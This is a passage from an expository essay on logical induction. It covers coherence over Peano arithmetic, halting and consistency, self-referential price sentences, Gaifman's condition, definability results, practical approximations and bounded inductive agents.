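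A Gaussian is easy to approximate with weights. We can divide the temperatures at 10, 20 and 30 degrees and allow only worlds where exactly one of the four intervals is correct. If we then give the intervals weights of ln 0.16, ln 0.34, ln 0.34 and ln 0.16, their probabilities in the network are exactly 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16.

A Markov logic network is much more convenient than logical induction for a small problem with known probabilities. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it needs a variable for every way of filling in each formula. To reason about a program, the network would need a variable for every intermediate state on every input. Drawing conclusions from that network isn't much easier than running the program, so the network is of little use for predicting a program that is too slow to run.

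## What does an expressive language add, and what does it cost?

For a small problem with a fixed list of constraints, we don't need logical induction. Take the threshold atoms X₁₀, X₂₀ and X₃₀ for a temperature, with their two ordering constraints. A program can go through all eight truth assignments, discard the four that break a constraint and give each of the others a probability of 1/4. The probability of a sentence is the total for the assignments that make it true:

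| | X₁₀ | X₂₀ | X₃₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After the observation "not X₁₀" | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

These probabilities are coherent from the start and change immediately after the observation. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the program could use Gaussian ones. With k atoms, the program has to check 2ᵏ assignments, which is infeasible for 300 atoms, but we know in advance that it will finish.

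Some infinite languages, too, have a method that can in principle decide whether any given sentence is true. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found one for sentences about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, even if they contain quantifiers. When temperatures are in whole degrees, the threshold rules for sums and differences are sentences of this kind.

The difficulty begins when a language has both addition and multiplication, because its sentences can then describe any computer program. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic must give probability 1 to true claims about the behaviour of computations, even those too large to run. The paper therefore looks for programs whose probabilities only approach a coherent distribution.

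### How a sentence describes a program

A theory *represents* a function f if it has a formula F(n, v) that identifies f's output. More precisely, for all numbers n and y, f(n) = y exactly when the theory proves

for all v, F(n, v) if and only if v = y

If f doubles its input, F(n, v) can be "v = n + n". The theory proves "for all v, v = 3 + 3 if and only if v = 6", so f(3) = 6.

For a program with a loop, the formula is longer. It means, roughly, that some list of machine states begins with the input n, ends with the output v, and has each state following from the one before by the program's rules. One large number can encode the whole list, much as a computer file is one long binary number, so the formula only needs to mention numbers.

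The sentence "f(3) > 4" is then short for "for all v, if F(3, v), then v > 4". As with "f(3) < g(3)", we can write it without running the program. It also covers any number of rounds of a loop, whereas every round needed new atoms when we described a program with atoms for each variable after each line. The drawback is that this sentence is a single atom, so the deductive process has to supply its links to other sentences.

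The definition requires a consistent theory. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it would also prove that f(3) is 7.

### Will a program ever stop?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. A logical inductor can't do this either, but its prices are informative for many programs.

Suppose a polynomial-time program writes down one program a day, and all of them halt. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of "the nth program halts" on day n approaches $1, even if the programs take an extremely long time to halt. Each of these sentences is a theorem, because a program's finished run proves that it halts, so this is a case of provability induction.

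Similarly, if the theory can prove for each program that it never halts, the price approaches zero. A market that prices every sentence at $1 would get the first sequence right but the second wrong.

The hardest case is a program that never halts although the theory can't prove this. Suppose a program tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the theory can't prove it, the program never halts. But the theory can't refute the sentence "the program halts", so the limiting price of that sentence is above zero.

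The inductor does learn not to expect the search to stop by any particular deadline. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "the search stops within f(n) steps" approaches zero as n grows. Each of these sentences is false, and the theory can refute it with a proof that traces the search for f(n) steps. The inductor learns the pattern long before anyone could run the search that far.

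Garrabrant and colleagues say that such programs end up in the "don't hold your breath" category. So do some very slow programs that do eventually halt, and the prices needn't separate the two kinds.

### Is the theory consistent?

We can turn consistency into a question about halting by writing a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, a logical inductor over it eventually gives a price near $1 on day n to the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols".

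The same result holds for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than the inductor's own theory. For example, an inductor over Peano arithmetic can learn to expect that the usual axioms of set theory yield no contradiction within any computable limit on proof length.

Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results unimpressive on their own, because the rule of treating every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction would do just as well. But under that rule, an inconsistent theory would count as consistent until the contradiction turned up. If an efficient program outputs one inconsistent theory a day, a logical inductor's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

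By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove the unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" unless it is inconsistent. The sentence's limiting price is therefore below 1, and it is also above 0. A user who is convinced that the sentence is true can condition on it. For a coherent reasoner, as Yuan describes, this removes every model in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

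In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues apply the result on halting to the deductive process. If the process is consistent, the inductor comes to assign a high probability to its staying consistent for any specified period. This matters because no plausible worlds remain once the process's list of sentences contradicts itself. However, the result holds only for computable deductive processes, so it doesn't cover a list of thermometer readings.

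### Sentences about the inductor's own prices

A logical inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. One such sentence is "On day 100, the price of A is between 70 and 80 cents", and the inductor assigns that sentence a price on day 100 too.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor learns to price such sentences correctly, except when the price they describe is close to either end of the stated range. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let Bₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of Aₙ is between 70 and 80 cents". We also choose a tolerance that shrinks to zero over time, such as 1/n on day n. The price of Bₙ approaches $1 on days when the price of Aₙ is inside the range by more than the tolerance, and $0 on days when it is outside by more than the tolerance. The theorem guarantees nothing about days when the price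 of Aₙ is within the tolerance of 70 or 80 cents.

The inductor can get this right on the same day because a trader's formula can include the price of Aₙ as a symbol. A trader can offer to buy Bₙ whenever that price is well inside the range. MarketMaker then has to find prices for Aₙ and Bₙ that fit together.

In the long run, the price of Aₙ on day n also approaches the inductor's expected value, on that day, for the price of Aₙ on some later day. So the inductor can't keep pricing new sentences at 30 cents while expecting to price them at 90 cents tomorrow. Likewise, a Bayesian detective who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer already believes it today.

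### "My price is below 50 cents"

Sentences about prices can also be paradoxical. Gödel's *diagonal lemma* gives a method of writing sentences that refer to themselves. For each day n, it gives a sentence Lₙ for which the theory proves

Lₙ is true if and only if the price of Lₙ on day n is below 50 cents

No price for Lₙ is accurate, as the following table shows:

| Price of Lₙ on day n | Truth value of Lₙ | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
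|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | true | buy | 60 cents |
| 49.9 cents | true | buy | 50.1 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sell | 50 cents |
| 60 cents | false | sell | 60 cents |

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for Lₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

If the price were below 45 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share at any price up to 45 cents and smoothly reduce its order to nothing as the price rises to 50 cents. Whenever it buys, the price is below 50 cents, so Lₙ is true and each share gains more than 50 cents. The trader would exploit the market by waiting for the list to settle each bet before making the next.

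The same argument works for any level below 50 cents, even 49.9. Above 50 cents, a similar trader sells. The price therefore can't keep returning to any level other than 50 cents.

The price can't always be slightly below 50 cents either, because every Lₙ would then be true and a trader that bought one share at a time would gain about 50 cents on each. By the results on calibration, the fraction of true sentences must come arbitrarily close to one half again and again. If we replace 50 cents with 80 cents in the definition, the price approaches 80 cents and the fraction keeps returning close to 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the price as so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

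This is possible only because the criterion excludes traders that switch abruptly from buying to selling.

The uncertainty about Lₙ is also temporary. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the day-n price precisely and check whether it was below 50 cents. The price of Lₙ then goes to $1 or $0.

These sentences also limit how far an inductor should defer to its later prices. Usually, if it learned that it would later price a sentence above 95 cents, it should give that sentence a probability of at least about 95%. But suppose a sentence says that its own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. If we condition on that price being exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false and its probability should be near zero. If we condition only on the price being very close to 50 cents, the probability should be about one half. This is why the self-trust theorem uses continuous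 conditions.

### Gaifman's condition

In exchange for this expressive power, logical inductors give up an appealing rule about generalizations. Let Q be a property of numbers. A probability distribution satisfies *Gaifman's condition* if the probability of "for all x, Q(x)" equals the limit of the probabilities of

Q(0), "Q(0) and Q(1)", "Q(0) and Q(1) and Q(2)", …

Coherence alone requires only that the generalization be no more probable than this limit, because it implies each of the finite conjunctions.

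Suppose that the first n instances are all true with probability 1/2 + 1/(2n), which falls towards 1/2. Gaifman's condition sets the probability of the generalization to 1/2. Without it, a coherent reasoner could choose 0.3 instead. This is how the two reasoners respond as they learn that more instances are true:

| Instances confirmed | With Gaifman's condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
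| 9 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.6 |

The second reasoner never gets past 0.6, because it gives some probability to worlds where every instance is true and the generalization is false. (If the limit of the conjunctions were zero, the generalization would have probability 0 either way, and no number of instances would help.)

Gaifman's condition implies that belief in a generalization tends to certainty as all its instances are confirmed, unless that belief starts at zero. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* adopts the condition but acknowledges a common objection to reasoning about infinitely many cases, that real experience is always finite. The paper replies that it is usually easier to prove results about limits first and improve on them afterwards.

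Logical inductors fail the condition because of non-dogmatism, which keeps the limiting probability of an unprovable generalization below 1 even if the theory proves every instance. Non-dogmatism follows from the criterion, so any algorithm that satisfies the criterion fails the condition too.

The practical loss is smaller than it sounds, because the inductor still learns to price each new instance near $1. It learns to do the same for "there is no counterexample below f(n)", for any computable f. The remaining uncertainty is about counterexamples beyond every computable bound.

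### Why no computable method satisfies every demand

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a workshop in July 2013 that no computable method can keep the other good properties and also satisfy Gaifman's condition. According to *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they concluded that if a computable method comes to believe every true generalization whose instances a program can check, and its limiting probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of a more complex kind.

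These more complex sentences have the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R for any two numbers. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every x there is a larger number y such that y and y + 2 are both prime.

To see the conflict, suppose a method has all the desired properties. Its prices are computable and converge. In the limit, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and no sentence has a higher price than any of its consequences. The method is non-dogmatic, and the theory proves only truths.

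First, suppose the twin prime conjecture is false. Then there are no twin primes above some number k. The sentence "For all y above k, y and y + 2 are not both prime" is a true generalization whose instances a program can check, so its limiting price is 1. It implies that the conjecture is false, so the conjecture's limiting price is 0.

Now suppose the conjecture is true. The theory can't refute it, so non-dogmatism makes its limiting price positive.

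The conjecture would therefore be true exactly when its limiting price is positive, which means there are a positive margin and a day such that the price is above the margin on every later day. The same reasoning works for every sentence of this form, so it would translate every question of the form "for every x, is there a y?" into one of the form "is there an x that works for all y?", with a computable check in both cases. No such translation exists, by a standard theorem of computability theory, so no method can have all these properties.

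A computable method that satisfied Gaifman's condition and the coherence rules would therefore give some true sentence of this form a limiting probability of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues keep non-dogmatism and give up Gaifman's condition. This seems the better choice, because a reasoner that doubts a true generalization can still predict all its instances, while one that gives a true sentence a limiting probability of zero has ruled it out without proof.

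### What if we don't insist on computability?

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask how complicated the probabilities must be if we keep Gaifman's condition. They start from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

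*Definability in arithmetic* is a weaker requirement than computability. Probabilities are definable if a single formula of arithmetic specifies, for every sentence and every n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. All computable probabilities are definable, and so are many that no program can compute.

Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic can't be definable if they satisfy Gaifman's condition. The proof works up from simple sentences to complex ones:

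1. Take "there exists an x such that R(x)", where a program can check R. If it is true, the theory can prove it by giving an example, so its probability is 1.
2. If it is false, the theory refutes R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on. Every finite "or" of these has probability 0, so by Gaifman's condition the whole sentence has probability 0.
3. A "for all" sentence is the negation of a "there exists" sentence, so it also has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
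4. Each additional quantifier works the same way, because its instances already have probability 1 or 0.

Every sentence of arithmetic therefore has probability 1 if it is true of the ordinary whole numbers and 0 if it isn't. A formula that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

Such a reasoner could still be uncertain about the weather, but it would have no uncertainty about arithmetic, which defeats the purpose of a theory of logical uncertainty. Gaifman and Snir had proposed counting probabilities as definable if they are definable for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain almost no arithmetic, so the proposal removes the reason for having a rich language.

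Gaifman's condition is hard to avoid if we picture the world as a numbered list of things, because "all swans are white" then means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows if every model contains only the things on the list. To drop it, we have to allow models with extra elements, such as "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2, …. In such a model, Q(0), Q(1), Q(2), … can all be true while "for all x, Q(x)" is false.

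### Probabilities that are computable only in the limit

Definable probabilities exist if they don't have to satisfy Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues build an example by going through all sentences in order. They accept each sentence unless the theory, together with the earlier choices, refutes it, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others get 0.

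No program can always tell whether a refutation exists. But a program can assume that there is none, keep searching, and revise its choices if it finds one. Its choice for each sentence changes only finitely many times, so it eventually stays fixed. Probabilities that a program can approach in this way are *limit-computable*.

A distribution with only zeros and ones leaves nothing to learn by conditioning, so the paper then mixes several of them. For example, we can start one construction with "the first swan is white" and another with its negation, and give each a weight of one half. The mixture is still limit-computable.

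No program can compute coherent probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic to any desired precision. If one could, we could go through the sentences and choose true or false for each, always keeping the joint probability of our choices above zero. At least one option would work at every step, and the program would eventually confirm it. The choices would form a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and Gödel's work implies that no program can produce one.

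Asking only for lower bounds that rise towards each probability doesn't help. In a coherent distribution, P(A) = 1 − P(not A), so a lower bound on P(not A) gives an upper bound on P(A). With both bounds, a program could compute the probabilities after all.

### Where logical inductors fit

Mercier and colleagues end by saying they still don't know how to define computable probabilities that learn logically. They don't mention logical induction, so the following comparison is an inference from their theorems and those of the 2016 paper.

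| Probabilities over Peano arithmetic | Coherent? | Gaifman's condition? | How accessible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical inductor's prices on one day | No | Not guaranteed | Computable |
| Its limiting prices | Yes | No | Limit-computable |
| Coherent probabilities with Gaifman's condition | Yes | Yes | Not definable in arithmetic |

The "no" in the first row applies to every day. An inductor's prices always break some rule of coherence, because the criterion requires them to be computable and no computable prices are coherent over Peano arithmetic. On any given day, the 2016 algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero, so it wrongly prices infinitely many theorems at zero.

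For the second row, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the limiting prices as limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues show that no coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic can be more accessible than that.

A logical inductor exists for any theory whose axioms a program can list, and its limiting prices are always limit-computable, so moving to a richer theory doesn't make the computability problem worse. Mercier and colleagues, by contrast, expect computable probabilities to become even harder to define in languages that can express the mathematics of physics.

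Mercier and colleagues are unimpressed by limit-computable probabilities because, at any finite stage, we don't know how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statistics also relies on results about limits, but those results often come with known rates of convergence.

This criticism applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices too. But the criterion also constrains the prices before the limit, whereas the construction with revised guesses puts no such constraint on its early guesses. Its program could be wrong about each new theorem until it found a refutation of the alternative. If a sequence of theorems can be computed efficiently, an inductor eventually prices each new one near $1 well before its proof arrives. The criterion doesn't specify when this begins, so it answers only part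 of the objection.

For future work, the paper suggests an approach close to logical induction. It would give probabilities to "impossible worlds", which needn't be consistent, and require only that a reasoner who has learned A and "if A then B" be certain of B. The plausible worlds of the 2016 paper are often impossible in this sense, but they obey the rules for connectives. Once A and "if A then B" are on the list, B is therefore true in every plausible world, though its price may take longer to reach $1.

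## How far can the framework be applied in practice?

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Their algorithm wastes computing power and can't select which questions to work on, and its good properties hold only in the long run. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly. They consider that theory useful anyway because practical *ensemble methods* share its basic idea. These methods combine the forecasts of many models, reward accuracy and penalize complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will lead to similar methods for logical questions.

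The program checker CBMC routinely restates problems about C code in atoms, so that step isn't the main obstacle. But CBMC's SAT solver only has to find one suitable truth assignment, while a logical inductor has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

### No finite record can violate the criterion

A logical inductor remains one when we overwrite finitely many days of its prices, but proving this takes some care, because a trader's trades may depend on an early price forever. Suppose a trader buys P₁(A) shares of A every day, and P₁(A) is 50 cents. If we overwrite that price with zero, the trader never buys anything, so a market that it used to exploit might now seem unexploitable.

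Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by copying the trader and replacing every early price in the copy's formulas with the original price, so the copy orders the same shares as the original trader. If it trades one share a day and we overwrite 100 days of prices, its holdings differ in value from the original trader's by at most $100. A fixed difference can't make unlimited gains limited, so the copy exploits the new market.

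Any finite record of prices is compatible with the criterion, so a user who wants to rely on a particular day's prices needs a numerical guarantee. The 2016 algorithm limits each trader's gains, but the limit is enormous for most traders. The betting market that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied does better, because its total penalty never exceeds the best trader's by more than a fixed amount, which is small for a market of 100 equally wealthy traders.

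*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction gives neither an effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task nor an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can achieve. A theory that provided both might predict the results of some machine learning experiments, making it unnecessary to run them.

### Logical inductors as models of reasoners

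People can also use logical inductors in theoretical arguments without running them. Levine suggests one such use in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

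FairBot checks only whether it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates. A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and Levine proposes the price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates" as a precise model of that confidence. Garrabrant and colleagues expect logical inductors to replace the logically omniscient agents in theories of games and economics.

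Such theories also need agents that make decisions, but the obvious way to build one from a logical inductor fails. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) traces the failure to claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

For example, suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 each day. It estimates each payoff conditional on its own choice and picks the option with the higher estimate. Suppose an early trader in the algorithm bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. If this bet pushes the estimate for the $10 option below $5, the agent takes the $5. The bet is then called off, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

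If the agent sometimes chose at random, it would occasionally take the $10 and the trader would lose money. Oesterheld and colleagues agree that randomizing helps, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it.

The algorithm also can't focus its computation on a question that matters for a decision. Someone who wants a good probability for Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has no obvious way to direct the algorithm's computing power towards related sentences.

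### Is the criterion too strong to approximate?

One objection is that the criterion requires protection against every efficient trader, however obscure. Practical approximations usually save work by ignoring small effects. But a trader that gains a millionth of a cent a day with limited risk eventually gains more than any given sum, so we can't ignore it and still meet the criterion.

A possible remedy is to guard only against simple traders, such as those with short programs. There are only about two million programs of at most 20 bits, so the list of traders would be finite. We would lose some of the theorems, because their proofs use traders with particular numbers written into their programs. For instance, a price could swing forever between 50.001 and 50.002 cents if every program on the list were too short to specify such precise levels.

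In return, we could get much tighter limits on traders' gains. Suppose we choose 100 traders, give each a budget of $1 and let each contribute a hundredth of the firm's orders. MarketMaker keeps the value of the firm's holdings below $1. In the worst case, one trader has gained G dollars and the other 99 have each lost their whole dollar, so the firm's holdings are worth (G − 99)/100 dollars. G must therefore be less than 199 on every day and in every plausible world, and the user would know this limit in advance.

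Limiting program length wouldn't remove the requirement to know the nth digit of pi by day n, because a short program can compute those digits. Strictly limiting running time might remove it. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

Garrabrant and colleagues similarly suggest picking a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders. A standard approximation method such as *gradient descent*, which improves a solution in small steps, could then find roughly stable prices.

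We can see why small steps help by returning to the trader that compares A with "not not A". The algorithm's rule for adjusting prices would swap prices of 40 and 60 cents forever. If we move each price by only a quarter of the trader's order, the prices approach each other:

| Step | Price of A | Price of "not not A" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
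| 3 | 0.4875 | 0.5125 |

With many traders and sentences, small steps might still cycle without converging. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it as an empirical question whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

Even with fewer traders, enforcing their budgets can mean checking 2ᵏ combinations of truth values for k atoms. This work arises because the framework starts from atoms and logical relations. In a limited subject with simple constraints, such as the ordering of thresholds, a special method could avoid checking every combination.

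Probability theory describes what a reasoner's beliefs should be, but in most realistic problems nobody can compute those beliefs exactly. People therefore use an approximation and need a separate theory to show how well it works. The logical induction criterion applies directly to the numbers a program produces as it runs, so a single theory covers both what to compute and how to compute it, though so far it connects the two only in the long run. Covering both is a point in the theory's favor despite its slow algorithm, and a faster method might keep this advantage.

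### Choosing between payoffs instead of pricing sentences

Oesterheld and colleagues replace sentences with a series of decisions. In each round, their agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward from 0 to 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

In place of traders, the theory has *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

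- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis's record must fall without limit. The record is the sum of the rewards in the tests minus the sum of the promises.

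One of their examples is a bet on pi. In round t, the agent can take a fixed payment, which varies from round to round, or it can receive the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ, which is 0 or 1. We assume that the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. Here is how the agent has to treat three hypotheses:

| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | What the agent must do |
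|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fixed payment | The payment | The payment | Estimate at least this much in all but finitely many rounds |
| Take the digit | 0.49 | 0.50 | Estimate at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds |
| Take the digit | 0.90 | 0.50 | Either estimate at least 0.90 or keep testing |

The third hypothesis loses about 0.4 per test, so its record is around −40 after 100 tests and the agent can reject its promises. The first two hypotheses keep their promises, so the agent can't go on rejecting them. We can repeat the argument for the second hypothesis with promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of one half and the fixed payment.

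Because the agent can't overestimate on average, it must also earn that much, which it can do only by almost always choosing the digit when the payment is below one half and the payment when it is above one half.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 90 cents for the digit loses an average of 40 cents each time it wins, and soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that adds up without limit, so a failed hypothesis eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the average loss from these tests small.

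The auction needs much less computation than a logical inductor. If every hypothesis needs at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t) steps multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. The highest bid is the estimate, so the agent doesn't have to search for stable prices. The reward arrives in the same round, so it doesn't have to check plausible worlds either. But if the factor grows slowly, new hypotheses join slowly, and a useful one may take a very long time to enter.

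This approach also handles numbers without using threshold atoms. If a temperature t lies between −20 and 40 degrees, an option can pay (t + 20)/60 dollars. If the temperature varies unpredictably around a mean of 20 degrees, the agent learns to prefer this option to fixed payments below about 67 cents. It doesn't learn how likely the temperature is to be below 10 degrees unless we also offer a bet on that.

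A boundedly rational inductive agent can also cope with some paradoxes about itself. In one decision problem, the first option always pays 50 cents. The second pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the other option. But the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 50 cents" always predicts the payoff correctly, so the inductive agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

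The theory loses the connection between beliefs. A logical inductor prices A, B and "A or B" together, and its limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The new agent states an estimate only for the option it chooses. It also needs a reward in every round, so it can't handle a bet on a sentence that nobody ever settles. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could restore coherence.

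Their theory is no better at guiding a single decision. They write that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent only has to learn to bet well over many rounds. They also leave open whether the theory can help anyone build better systems.

### Making beliefs agree only with their neighbours

We could instead keep sentences but relax the demand that all the reasoner's beliefs be coherent. The reasoner would check only small groups of related beliefs and repair the contradictions it found there.

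Suppose a reasoner gives each of three atoms, A, B and C, a probability of 50%, and gives 90% to each of "A and B differ", "B and C differ" and "A and C differ". Any two atoms can differ 90% of the time, so the reasoner finds no contradiction when it checks one pair at a time. But each atom is either true or false, so at least two of the three must have the same value in every world. At most two of the "differ" sentences can therefore be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.7.

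A logical inductor can't keep these prices forever. Each day, a trader could sell one share of each "differ" sentence for a total of $2.70 and owe at most $2, making at least 70 cents in every plausible world, even if the list is empty. A standard applied only to pairs would allow the same prices.

A *probabilistic dependency graph* can represent this situation. It has a node for each variable, and arrows that carry probabilities for one variable given another. The arrows may contradict one another, and a score measures how far the graph's probabilities are from fitting any single distribution. In our example, if all three arrows count equally, the closest coherent distribution gives each "differ" sentence a probability of two thirds. The reasoner can keep its three beliefs at 90% for now and use the score to see that they are inconsistent.

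The three "differ" sentences conflict, so no plausible world remains if we put them all on a deductive process's list, but we can still use the graph to reason about each pair. An arrow can also represent the fact that a thermometer is right 95% of the time, which we can't put on the list, and a node can be a variable with more than two values.

However, finding the closest distribution for a whole graph can again mean considering 2ᵏ combinations for k atoms. Checking only small groups avoids this computation, but then we have to say which beliefs count as neighbours and how quickly a repair must spread to the rest. Otherwise, local consistency is too vague to serve as a standard, because a reasoner could miss any contradiction by choosing its groups badly.

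For a small set of forecasts, we can choose the groups of related questions ourselves. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests a forecaster's probabilities for logically related questions, such as a question and its negation. It measures an inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee whatever the answers are. This test is closer to the Dutch book standard than to logical induction, because it judges the probabilities given at one moment.
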